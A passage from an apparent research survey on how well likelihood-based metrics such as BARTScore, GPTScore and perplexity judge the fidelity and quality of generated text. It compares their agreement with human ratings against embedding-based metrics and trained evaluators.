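A language model assigns probability to strings of tokens, and many strings can express the same meaning. Suppose a model gives a true statement a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among 100 phrasings, and gives a probability of 0.05 to a false statement that has only one natural phrasing. The true statement is twelve times as probable as the false one, but each phrasing of it has a probability of only 0.006, so the false sentence is about eight times as probable as any single true sentence.

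Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and studied it in multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

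Another example from Holtzman and colleagues begins "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. Both are good explanations, but the first was about 55 times as probable, and both scored lower than a worse explanation, "it was crowded". Holtzman and colleagues then had the model score the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. Both times gave about −12, and both scored higher than "it was crowded". BARTScore's candidate-to-reference direction has the same advantage, since the scored words are the same for every candidate.

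Holtzman and colleagues think this competition is the main reason plain probability does worse than PMI, but their figures support that only weakly. They reversed a whole set of cause-and-effect questions and tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Plain probability's accuracy rose for four models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%.

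*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition between synonyms cannot change which answer ranks first if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.1 is left for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

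Whole summaries never come close to meeting that condition. A conditional score of −10 is a probability of about 0.000045, so almost all the probability lies on texts outside the comparison. Paraphrases could therefore change the ranking, though this doesn't show that they do. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to list the options in the prompt. This concentrated probability on the options for all the models they tried, but its effect on accuracy was mixed, and some models, such as OPT 30B, became less accurate.

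Splitting probability among many strings can also favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 87% of pairs. When Krestnikov added up the probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, the correct solution held only 59% against that total, where 50% would mean no preference. Most of its apparent advantage arose because the model had spread the probability of errors over many strings.

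### Falsehoods that are probable

In the same study, Krestnikov also trained models on errors that all followed one consistent false rule. Each problem then had only one wrong solution, so probability was not split among several. When true and false solutions were equally common, models of every size showed no preference for the true ones. When 60% of the solutions were false, a model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred the false one in 90%. Models did shift some probability toward the truth when a different kind of rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this. The largest models in the study had about 3 billion parameters and learned only synthetic mathematics, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial systems. But the experiment does show that training to predict text does not by itself filter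 out a falsehood that is consistent and common.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces false output to several sources. A model may pick up errors, such as conspiracy theories, from its training data. It may also be poor at a task, such as counting letters. And some facts, like birthdays, are arbitrary, so a model that has not memorised them cannot work them out from a pattern. For arbitrary facts, the paper proves that a model's error rate is at least the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once), minus corrections that become small if the training set is large, each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur once, the model will get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

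Calibration means, loosely, that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies on average. This is desirable in a forecaster, but it does not make false statements improbable. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must produce false statements at about the rate of the "missing mass", the probability of the true statements absent from its training data. The theorem assumes that facts are sparse among the possible statements and that no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than another. Its bound stops being useful once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

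Both theorems concern facts that a model has to recall. The input to a likelihood metric usually includes a source that supplies the facts, so neither theorem limits how well a conditional score can work. However, they show that the part of the score that depends only on the text does not measure whether the text is true.

### The case of a perfect model

A defender of likelihood metrics can reply that these are flaws in the models. A perfect model of writers who are always faithful to their source would give every false summary a probability of zero, and so a log-likelihood of minus infinity, because those writers never produce one. Any summary they might produce would score higher, however rare its wording.

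The argument is valid, but its assumptions fail in practice. Writers are not always faithful to their sources. Tam and colleagues checked the reference summaries in two standard news datasets for training summarisation models. In their final set of fully supported summaries, about 90% of those from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, and about 30% of those from CNN/Daily Mail had needed editing. The faulty summaries usually contained information that was true but missing from the article. A model trained on such summaries learns to treat unsupported details as normal.

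Even a few careless writers can make a false sentence more probable than a true one. Suppose 1% of writers are careless and produce a certain stock sentence, false in this case, with a probability of 0.02. The other 99% are faithful and produce a clumsy but true sentence with a probability of 0.00001. A perfect model of the whole group assigns the false sentence a probability of 0.0002 and the true one about 0.00001, so the false one is about 20 times as probable.

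Real models are also only approximations, and they give every string a probability above zero. An error therefore lowers a text's score by only a finite amount, which fluent wording can offset.

The candidates may also differ from what faithful writers produce. Summary A, "Deaths among the 400 were by the drug not lowered", is accurate, but hardly any professional would write it. A perfect model of professional writers would give it a probability near zero, just as it would a false summary. Its score would be a bad guide to fidelity even though it modeled those writers correctly. Lin and colleagues describe this mismatch between the text a model learned from and the text it has to score.

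In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested how well probability tracks correctness in versions of Qwen and Olmo with up to 8 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, coding and instruction following. Across different questions in a benchmark, answers with higher model probability were often more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. But when they compared 32 sampled answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on the mathematics benchmark, where it was positive.

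A likelihood metric that ranks several summaries of one article makes the second kind of comparison. The parallel is loose, because Zenn and Geiping measured the correctness of answers rather than fidelity to a source, and each model scored only its own output, all of which it found fairly probable. Their results also give likelihood metrics some support, because the correlation tended to be higher where the model answered more questions correctly. Probability may therefore become a better guide as models improve at the task.

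### A proof that perplexity can hide errors

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about choosing between models rather than between texts. Developers often prefer the model with the lowest perplexity on a set of correct answers, but the paper shows that a model can have very low perplexity on a correct answer and still get the answer wrong.

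The proof uses a simple task. A model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and has to copy the string. The researchers measure log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct bits. Their main proposition has three conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, with "compact" position embeddings. Most of the usual methods for encoding the order of tokens qualify.
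- The model always outputs the bit it considers more probable.
- There is an infinite string of which the model can copy every initial stretch, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, however small, there is a length beyond which the following holds. For every greater length there is a string that the model copies incorrectly, although its log-perplexity on that string is below

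−log(1 − γ) + ε

With γ = 0.01, the first term is about 0.01, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.01. With γ = 0, the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches zero, the best possible value.

The proof starts from a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model gives them almost the same output probabilities. Take a long string that the model copies with confidence, and flip one bit. In a string of 10,000 bits, that changes 0.01% of the positions. For a long enough string, the probabilities barely change, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The researchers assume that the computer keeps log-probabilities finite, so the penalty for the mistake is also finite, and averaging divides it by the length of the string. A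 penalty of 14 adds only 0.0014 to the log-perplexity of a string of 10,000 bits.

The error is diluted here as it was in the 100-token summary, but the proof guarantees that such an error exists. It does not establish how long the string must be for a particular model, so Veličković and colleagues ran tests on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and on a small transformer that they trained to copy. They compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the models kept copying the 0s with high probability, but the probability of a correct final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early, but they followed the same trend.

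The paper's second argument concerns confidence and does not depend on averaging over a long text. It considers a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its log-perplexity is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model with an accuracy of 70% and a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.63. A model with an accuracy of 80% and a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.93. The second model is right more often but has the worse perplexity, because each of its mistakes has a log loss of 4.6. It would need an accuracy of about 86% to match the first model at 0.99 confidence.

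Veličković and colleagues plot such break-even points as curves of equal perplexity, which show how accurate a model must become to offset a given rise in confidence. A perfectly confident model must be perfectly accurate. The plot also shows cases where perplexity improves as accuracy falls. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.55, while one with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a lower log-perplexity of 0.50.

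To see how often this happens in training, the researchers saved a model every 100 steps as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy, and the most accurate saved version had one of the worst perplexities.

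The copying argument implies that a false copy can get a higher conditional score than a faithful one. If the source is a very long run of 0s that ends in a 1, a faithful copy and a false copy that ends in a 0 differ only in the last bit. The model assigns them identical probabilities up to that bit, then assigns a higher probability to the 0, so the false copy scores higher. A long document whose meaning depends on one "not" may pose the same problem, although the proof does not establish the length at which a real model would begin to fail to account for the word. Nor does the proposition prove that any given false summary will outscore a true one, because GPTScore and BARTScore hold the model fixed and vary the text.

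The curves of equal perplexity matter when a user chooses a scoring model, before scoring any text. The candidate with the lowest perplexity may not be the best at separating correct text from incorrect text, particularly when the texts are unlike its training data.

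## Why the scores are hard to interpret

In the drug-trial example, the clumsy but accurate summary A had an average log-probability of −1.40 per token, which means the model gave a typical token about a one-in-four chance. A user can't tell from this number whether the summary is good or accurate, or which words lowered its score.

### A score without a fixed scale

A log-likelihood has no lower limit, and no particular value separates acceptable from unacceptable text, whereas both ends of a 1-to-5 human rating scale have a meaning. The score also depends on the article being summarized, so a summary of a story full of stock phrases will tend to score higher than an equally good summary of a story full of unusual names.

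Lai and colleagues give an example of two summaries, of different articles, that got almost the same score from their own metric, which also averages token log-probabilities. The first scored −2.39, and human raters gave it 5.0 for coherence and 4.3 for relevance. The second scored slightly better, at −2.34, but its ratings were 1.0 and 2.3. It was a string of loosely connected sentences that ended with the question "who is v. stiviano?". Raters gave it 4.7 for consistency with the source, so the score was not badly wrong about fidelity. But a user could not tell from the two scores alone that one summary was far worse.

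An average also hides how the token scores are spread. A ten-token sentence averages −1.4 if every token scores −1.4, which suggests mildly unusual wording throughout. It has the same average if nine tokens score −0.5 and one, perhaps from a wrong name, scores −9.5 (a probability of about 0.00007).

Scores from different models are not comparable. Changing the prompt also shifts the scores, because each probability depends on all the text before it. How well the scores rank texts may change less. When Lai and colleagues tried seven prompts with their metric, its correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.378 and 0.444 for coherence and between 0.319 and 0.346 for fluency. A user who changes the prompt halfway through a project still has to rescore the earlier texts.

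### Instructions, examples and model versions

GPTScore's instructions had only a small effect in Fu and colleagues' own experiments, even though each instruction names the quality to evaluate, which should make the scores easier to interpret. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings for Chinese-to-English translations, averaged across 19 models and multiplied by 100.

| Human rating | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and examples |
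|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.4 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Fluency | 10.2 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Overall quality | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

For the GPT-3 models alone, the instruction lowered the average for accuracy from 27.2 to 27.1. On SummEval's summaries, instructions raised the averages for the four rated qualities by 0.9 to 2.2 points. On Newsroom, another set of news summaries, the averages for coherence and relevance did not change. Small effects are unsurprising, because the model scores the same words after almost the same input. Even when the instruction asked about fluency, the score's correlation with fluency ratings was only 11.1, so it was still not a good measure of fluency.

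Adding examples of good outputs helped more, but not for every model. The smallest GPT-3 model's correlation with accuracy ratings fell from 23.7 to 21.5 with two examples, then rose to 29.5 with twelve. Fu and colleagues attribute such early drops to a few examples being one-sided. The correlation for text-davinci-003, one of the two largest GPT-3 models, stayed between 29.3 and 30.7 however many examples it received.

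Wording mattered much more in the dialogue tests, where GPTScore uses the probability of the answer "Yes" to a question about the conversation. Fu and colleagues first defined "interesting" with the question "Is this response interesting to the conversation?" When they changed it to "Is this an interesting response that is specific and engaging?", the correlation with ratings of interest rose from 30.8 to 48.6. An appendix gives the starting value as 36.9, which would make the gain smaller but still large.

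The choice of model version can matter even more. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI tuned the later one using human feedback. Fu and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 did significantly better on summarisation but worse on dialogue. Its average correlation with human ratings was 32.8 for single replies, compared with 38.3 for text-davinci-001, and 13.5 for whole conversations, compared with 54.3. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps the two gaps.) For two of the ten qualities rated in whole conversations, text-davinci-003's correlation was negative, so it tended to give higher scores to conversations that people rated lower.

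Fu and colleagues did not explain the reversal and called for more research into tuning with human feedback. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are no guide to current ones. But they show that upgrading the model can make a metric much worse on one task while improving it on another. A user would discover this only by comparing the new scores with human ratings.

### Which token lowered the score?

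An evaluator can display the probability of each token instead of reporting only the total. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that colours each token of a model's output by its probability, with dark green for 0.8 and above and light green for 0.6 to 0.8. The tool also lists the model's alternative tokens, so that an auditor with no background in statistics can see where the model was uncertain.

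The colours show how probable a token was but not why. In the drug-trial example, the odd word "by" and the false word "lowered" would have the same colour, and a correct but rare surname could have it too. The lowest scores often fall on tokens that carry no facts. In the well-rated summary that Lai and colleagues print, the three lowest-scoring tokens are punctuation marks, at −7.98, −7.07 and −6.36. In the poorly rated one, the final full stop scored −11.03, apparently because it came straight after a question mark.

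Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, measured how much of a difference in perplexity comes from the tokens that should matter, which they call pivotal tokens. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt correctly labels the first sentence as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and another swaps the sentences. A model that relies on the grammatical rule should assign lower perplexity to the correct prompt, and most of the difference should come from the pivotal tokens, "herself" and "himself".

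They computed each token's perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability, in both prompts and took the absolute difference. Their first measure is the pivotal tokens' share of the sum of these differences. If "herself" differs by 6, "himself" by 4 and all the other tokens by a total of 10, the share is 10/20, or 50%. The second measure is the average share per pivotal token, here 25%, minus the median share across all tokens. It also accounts for whether the difference favours the correct prompt.

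Prins and colleagues tested four open models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. In a check using nonsense sentences whose only meaningful difference was one real word, that word accounted for most of the difference in perplexity. The main tasks covered pronouns, nouns that do or do not suit the rest of the sentence, ambiguous sentences, and stereotypes. On the second measure, the pivotal tokens sometimes accounted for the whole difference in the ambiguity task, but for at most about 50% in the other three.

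That 50% ceiling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs in those three tasks typically have two pivotal tokens, and if two tokens account for the entire difference between a pair, their average share is 50%. Two other results do not depend on this averaging. Models could be accurate, meaning they gave the correct prompt a lower perplexity, without a high pivotal share on the first measure. And in the stereotype task, full stops contributed to the difference in all four models, though they have nothing to do with whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. Prins and colleagues suggest that this contribution may reflect the probability the model assigned to the sentence continuing.

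The percentages do not apply directly to BARTScore or GPTScore. The prompts asked about the sentences themselves and gave no source text to check them against. The researchers also chose perplexity because it magnifies the effect of very improbable tokens. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 raises a token's perplexity by 50, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by 2. Both falls lower the log-likelihood, which BARTScore and GPTScore use, by 0.69.

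### Position and word order

A token's score also depends on its position in the text. Lai and colleagues found that BARTScore gives systematically lower scores to the first five or so tokens of a summary, a pattern they call "warm-up". They attribute this to the left-to-right model, which has seen little of the summary when it scores these tokens. Their metric, DiffScore, hides tokens at random and predicts them from the words on both sides.

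Low scores at the start of a text lower the average more for short texts than for long ones. Suppose the first five tokens of any summary average −4 and the rest average −1. A 10-token summary would then average −2.5 and a 50-token summary −1.3, even if they were equally good.

Lai and colleagues measured the standard deviation of token scores at each position and averaged it over positions. The average was 5.61 for BARTScore and 2.31 for DiffScore, which they describe as a 2.4-fold reduction in positional bias. But the two metrics' scores differ in size. When they divided the spread by the size of the scores, the results were almost equal, at 0.181 for BARTScore and 0.174 for DiffScore. Most of the apparent reduction therefore comes from comparing raw numbers on different scales.

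The test of word order is more convincing. It used 200 pairs of sentences that state the same invented fact in two ways, such as "Daphne Barrington authored 'Shattered Light'" and its passive version. If word order did not matter, the facts that scored highest in one form would also score highest in the other. The rank correlation between the two forms' scores was only 0.267 for BARTScore. DiffScore did better, at 0.471, but its ranking also changed considerably with word order.

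### When a model's probabilities are hidden

Many users cannot compute these scores with the model they would prefer. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that token probabilities for many commercial models are not public for the prompt, the output or both. *LLM-FACETS* lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return the probabilities of generated tokens. Those are enough for a judge that generates a verdict such as "Yes" or "4", but a likelihood metric needs the probabilities of tokens in text that the user supplies.

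Researchers therefore often substitute an open model, which they can run themselves. A metric such as GPTScore can use any capable model to score a summary, whichever system wrote it, so the only risk is that the substitute evaluates less well. But measuring the writing model's confidence in its own text requires that model's probabilities, which a substitute can only approximate.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested whether one model's token probabilities could substitute for another's in detecting factual errors. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages without source material, and annotators checked all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an inaccuracy. The researchers measured how well token probabilities identified these sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, where perfect detection scores 100 and random guessing scores 72.96.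 GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83.21, while those of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, did "noticeably worse". A likely reason is that a low probability from LLaMA may only mean that LLaMA had not learned the fact or gave different wording a higher probability.

Newer substitutes are more capable, but the recent tests concern AI agents' actions rather than prose. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, found that an open model's probabilities helped rank correct software commands above wrong ones, although the best way to use them depended on the kind of error. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that multiplying the token probabilities gave "nearly useless" estimates, because long actions all came out close to zero. Correcting for length helped, but the best version varied by benchmark. These results don't show how well a substitute judges whether a summary is faithful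 to its source.

### Evaluators that explain their verdicts

InstructScore and TIGERScore, both from 2023, use language models to identify errors in a text and deduct fixed amounts from its score, so a user can trace a low score to particular errors. But if the model reports an error that isn't there, the text's score will be too low.

*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from scoring. It evaluates exam-style questions that a model has written from a passage and an intended answer. A small trained classifier first checks each question for ten kinds of error, such as contradicting the passage or asking for information missing from it. A language model then receives the diagnosis in its prompt, scores the question on one quality and explains the score.

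Tests by Fu, Wei and colleagues suggest that users should not trust a general-purpose model's list of errors without checking it. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to identify the errors, its list exactly matched the annotated one for 38.6% of questions, and 47.6% of the labels it assigned were wrong. A small version of LLaMA 3 matched exactly for 8.6% of questions, and 77.3% of its labels were wrong. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The best trained classifier exactly matched the annotated list for 75.7% of questions, and 17.5% of its labels were wrong.

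Accurate diagnoses did make the scores agree better with human ratings. With LLaMA 3 as the evaluator, the average correlation on a pilot set (again multiplied by 100) was 29.3 without a diagnosis, 46.2 with the classifier's diagnosis, and 50.4 when people supplied the errors. Stronger evaluators gained less. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's average rose only from 33.1 to 34.6. Naming errors alone did not make an evaluator more accurate. InstructScore and TIGERScore averaged 17.7 and 14.5 on the same questions, below GPTScore's 18.4, though neither was designed specifically for question generation.

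A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a sensible score either. Without a diagnosis, LLaMA 3 gave the top answerability score to 83.7% of the questions that people had rated poor on answerability. With one, it still gave the top score to 71.7% of them. Fu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis sometimes doesn't change the evaluator's score, because nothing in the method forces the score to follow from the errors. The listed errors then don't explain the score, even if they are real. A user can at least check a named error against the passage, which isn't possible with a bare score of −1.4.

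## Agreement with human ratings, compared with embedding-based metrics and trained evaluators

Even when a single score is hard to interpret, users can check whether a metric's scores agree with human ratings over many texts. In early comparisons, likelihood metrics agreed with ratings of fidelity much better than BERTScore did, and in translation they matched human ratings nearly as well as evaluators trained on such ratings. Later comparisons are less favourable, and some of the agreement may come from fluency or copied wording rather than fidelity.

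### Summaries

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on part of SummEval. For each article, they computed the Spearman correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings across summaries from different models, then averaged over articles. When the ratings measured consistency with the source, the average correlation was 0.197 for BERTScore and 0.308 to 0.370 for three versions of BARTScore. GPTScore reached 0.451 with text-curie-001, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. It reached 0.446 without an instruction, so almost all of its lead came from the plain conditional score.

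BERTScore was at a disadvantage in this test because it normally compares a summary with a reference, while the experts judged consistency against the article, which GPTScore had in its input. GPTScore's lead disappeared where resemblance to a reference is more useful. For relevance, which is how well a summary selects important content, BERTScore scored 0.347 and GPTScore with text-curie-001 scored 0.332. On REALSumm, where people counted how much of the reference's content each summary covered, simple word overlap (ROUGE-1) scored 0.464 and GPTScore with text-curie-001 scored 0.451.

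Yuan and colleagues had earlier reported a more direct test of fidelity using the Rank19 dataset, which pairs each of 373 source sentences with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. A version of BARTScore with further training on news summaries scored the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, close to the human figure of 83.9%, while BERTScore did so 71.3% of the time. Without that training, BARTScore's accuracy was only 68.4%, so a likelihood metric's success can depend heavily on whether its model has been trained on the task.

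BARTScore's success did not extend to dialogue. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the version trained on news summaries had an average correlation of −0.085 with ratings of whole conversations, compared with 0.398 for DynaEval, an evaluator designed for dialogue. GPTScore did better with one GPT-3 model, but it scored the likelihood of a "Yes" verdict on the conversation rather than the likelihood of the chatbot's own words.

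### Translation

In translation, Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with COMET and BLEURT, both trained on human ratings. They used translations into English from seven languages, taken from the 2019 WMT competition. The average Kendall correlations were:

| Metric | Kind | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.317 |
| BLEURT | Trained evaluator | 0.325 |
| PRISM | Likelihood | 0.326 |
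| BARTScore, best version | Likelihood | 0.337 |
| COMET | Trained evaluator | 0.339 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.34 means that the metric and the raters prefer the same translation in 67% of pairs, since the share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2. The gap between BERTScore and COMET is therefore only about one pair in a hundred. The best version of BARTScore also relied slightly on human ratings, because Yuan and colleagues chose its prompt, "such as", by testing candidates on data from the previous year's competition. Without the prompt, its correlation was 0.331.

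GPTScore's translation results suggest that likelihood metrics measure more than fluency. On average, its scores correlated more strongly with human ratings of accuracy than of fluency, both with instructions and examples (0.30 against 0.16) and without them (0.27 against 0.10).

If a metric tracked accuracy only because accurate translations tend to be fluent, its correlations would roughly satisfy

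r(metric, accuracy) = r(metric, fluency) × r(fluency, accuracy)

The last factor is at most 1, so the correlation with accuracy could not exceed the correlation with fluency. Without instructions, GPTScore's correlation with accuracy was more than twice its correlation with fluency. Part of the gap may come from the fluency ratings, because no metric can correlate well with ratings that are noisy or nearly all the same. The model's input also included a reference with the right meaning. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the score responds to meaning as well as wording.

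*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares PRISM with translation metrics from around 2023 on five measures. On four of them, PRISM ranked 12th, 25th, 27th and 30th, while BERTScore ranked between 8th and 13th, and GEMBA-MQM, a prompted LLM judge that looks for translation errors, ranked between 3rd and 6th. On the fifth, PRISM ranked 14th, just ahead of both. XCOMET, a later trained evaluator, ranked between 9th and 22nd across all five.

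None of the nine baselines in WMT's 2025 competition was a likelihood metric. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists three that count overlapping words or characters, two that compare embeddings, and four trained evaluators. The competition covered 16 language pairs and used source texts chosen to be hard to translate. Large language models, some prompted and some further trained, were best at identifying the better of two translation systems.

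On individual segments, however, the highest-ranked metrics were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare embeddings, and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. All three need a reference, and none is trained on human ratings. They outranked trained evaluators that had led in recent years, a result that Lavie and colleagues call surprising and do not fully explain. The 2025 results therefore don't support the view that newer kinds of metric always beat older ones. They also don't show how a likelihood metric with a current model would have done.

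### A wider comparison from 2026

Lai and colleagues re-ran many of these tests in May 2026 and added UniEval, AlignScore and G-Eval. The table shows results for translation and for the fidelity of summaries. Each column uses a different correlation coefficient (Kendall, Spearman and Pearson, from left to right), so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Metric | Kind | Translation, WMT19 | Fidelity, SummEval | Fidelity, QAGS-XSUM |
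|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Embedding-based | 0.343 | 0.190 | 0.138 |
| BARTScore | Likelihood | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.227 |
| GPTScore | Likelihood | 0.312 | 0.386 | 0.119 |
| UniEval | Trained evaluator | 0.254 | 0.403 | 0.136 |
| AlignScore | Trained evaluator | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.190 |
| G-Eval | Prompted judge | 0.306 | 0.412 | 0.208 |

On SummEval, BARTScore and GPTScore correlate about twice as strongly as BERTScore with human ratings of fidelity, and come close to UniEval and G-Eval. They also beat AlignScore, which was designed only to measure fidelity. On Rank19, AlignScore does better, picking the correct sentence 84.5% of the time, compared with about 80% for BARTScore and GPTScore. In translation, BARTScore and BERTScore perform about equally well. UniEval and AlignScore do poorly, probably because they were trained on tasks unlike translation. The translation comparison does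 not include COMET.

The GPTScore figures probably understate what the method can do, because Lai and colleagues ran it on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. In the original GPTScore tests on SummEval, the correlation with consistency ratings rose from 0.355 with a 350-million-parameter OPT model to 0.457 with a 6.7-billion-parameter one. Lai and colleagues' metric, DiffScore, also relies on token probabilities but takes them from an 8-billion-parameter model. Without further training, it scored 0.345 on translation, 0.477 on SummEval fidelity and 0.207 on QAGS-XSUM. The SummEval score suggests that token probabilities from a newer model can agree with fidelity ratings better than the older metrics in the table do, but the researchers who designed DiffScore reported that score themselves.

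G-Eval's average correlation on translation, 0.306, may not be reliably lower than BARTScore's 0.342. G-Eval's correlations for the seven languages, such as 0.12 for Finnish and 0.52 for Russian, are all multiples of 0.02, as would be expected if Lai and colleagues tested it on about 100 pairs per language. The standard error of its average would then be about 0.04, which is about as large as the gap between the two metrics.

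Published figures also vary between papers, even for the same metric and dataset. BERTScore's correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings is 0.110 in Yuan and colleagues' paper, 0.197 in Fu and colleagues' and 0.190 in Lai and colleagues'. Differences of a few hundredths between metrics therefore mean little unless the metrics were measured in the same test, and even then the differences may not recur in another.

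### Copied wording

Agreement with fidelity ratings almost disappears on QAGS-XSUM. This dataset and its companion, QAGS-CNN, each contain about 240 summaries, all from one summarisation model per dataset. Annotators judged whether each sentence was correct.

In Lai and colleagues' test on QAGS-CNN, likelihood metrics correlated more strongly with human judgments than all the other metrics did. BARTScore had a correlation of 0.714 and GPTScore 0.690, compared with 0.613 for G-Eval, 0.578 for AlignScore and 0.509 for BERTScore. BARTScore's scores accounted for about half of the variance in the human judgments on QAGS-CNN (0.714 squared is 0.51) but about 5% on QAGS-XSUM, where no metric had a correlation above 0.25. QAGS-XSUM has so few summaries that a correlation near 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.13 in either direction, so the order of the metrics on it is largely uncertain.

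Copying may explain much of the drop. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles often reuse the article's sentences, while XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one newly worded sentence. A copied sentence is usually faithful and easy for a model to predict when the article is in its input, so a likelihood metric can separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones partly by favoring copied text. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with its article, shows the same pattern. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, its correlation with fidelity was 0.459 on QAGS-CNN and only 0.097 on QAGS-XSUM.

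Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since BARTScore did much better than ROUGE-2 on QAGS-CNN. The summaries in QAGS-XSUM also came from a version of BART, the model BARTScore uses, so the metric probably scored most of them as fluent and fairly probable, whether or not they were true.

Evaluators built to check facts also rely on shared wording. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined five of them on 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim. Three were MiniCheck models, which are trained to check claims against documents, and the other two were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to act as judges. Godbole and Jia sorted the claims by the share of their word pairs that also occurred in the document.

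The evaluators often accepted unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the document. In summarisation and long-form question answering, they caught only about half of these claims, so a summary that copied a sentence but changed one name could pass. They also often rejected supported claims that were heavily paraphrased, so an accurate summary in different words could fail.

Average accuracy can hide differences in the errors that evaluators make. Godbole and Jia used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The two best evaluators, GPT-4 Turbo and the largest MiniCheck model, had similar scores of 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims as unsupported. On five of the 14 datasets, counting the parts of one collection separately, both evaluators flagged fewer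 than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On questions that needed expert knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while the MiniCheck model's rates were nearly the reverse.

These evaluators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on shared wording. Still, the result shows that trained evaluators, not only likelihood metrics, can reward a false text for its surface features.

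### Answers labelled true or false

Correlations show whether a metric ranks texts in roughly the right order, but many users need a decision about each text, such as whether an answer contains a false statement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 900 answers from three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to the same 300 general-knowledge questions. An annotator marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false claim. A correct answer could include true details missing from the short reference and still count as correct.

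The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and gave the same label as the first in 90.3% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 49.5% agreement, so kappa was (0.903 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495), or 0.81.

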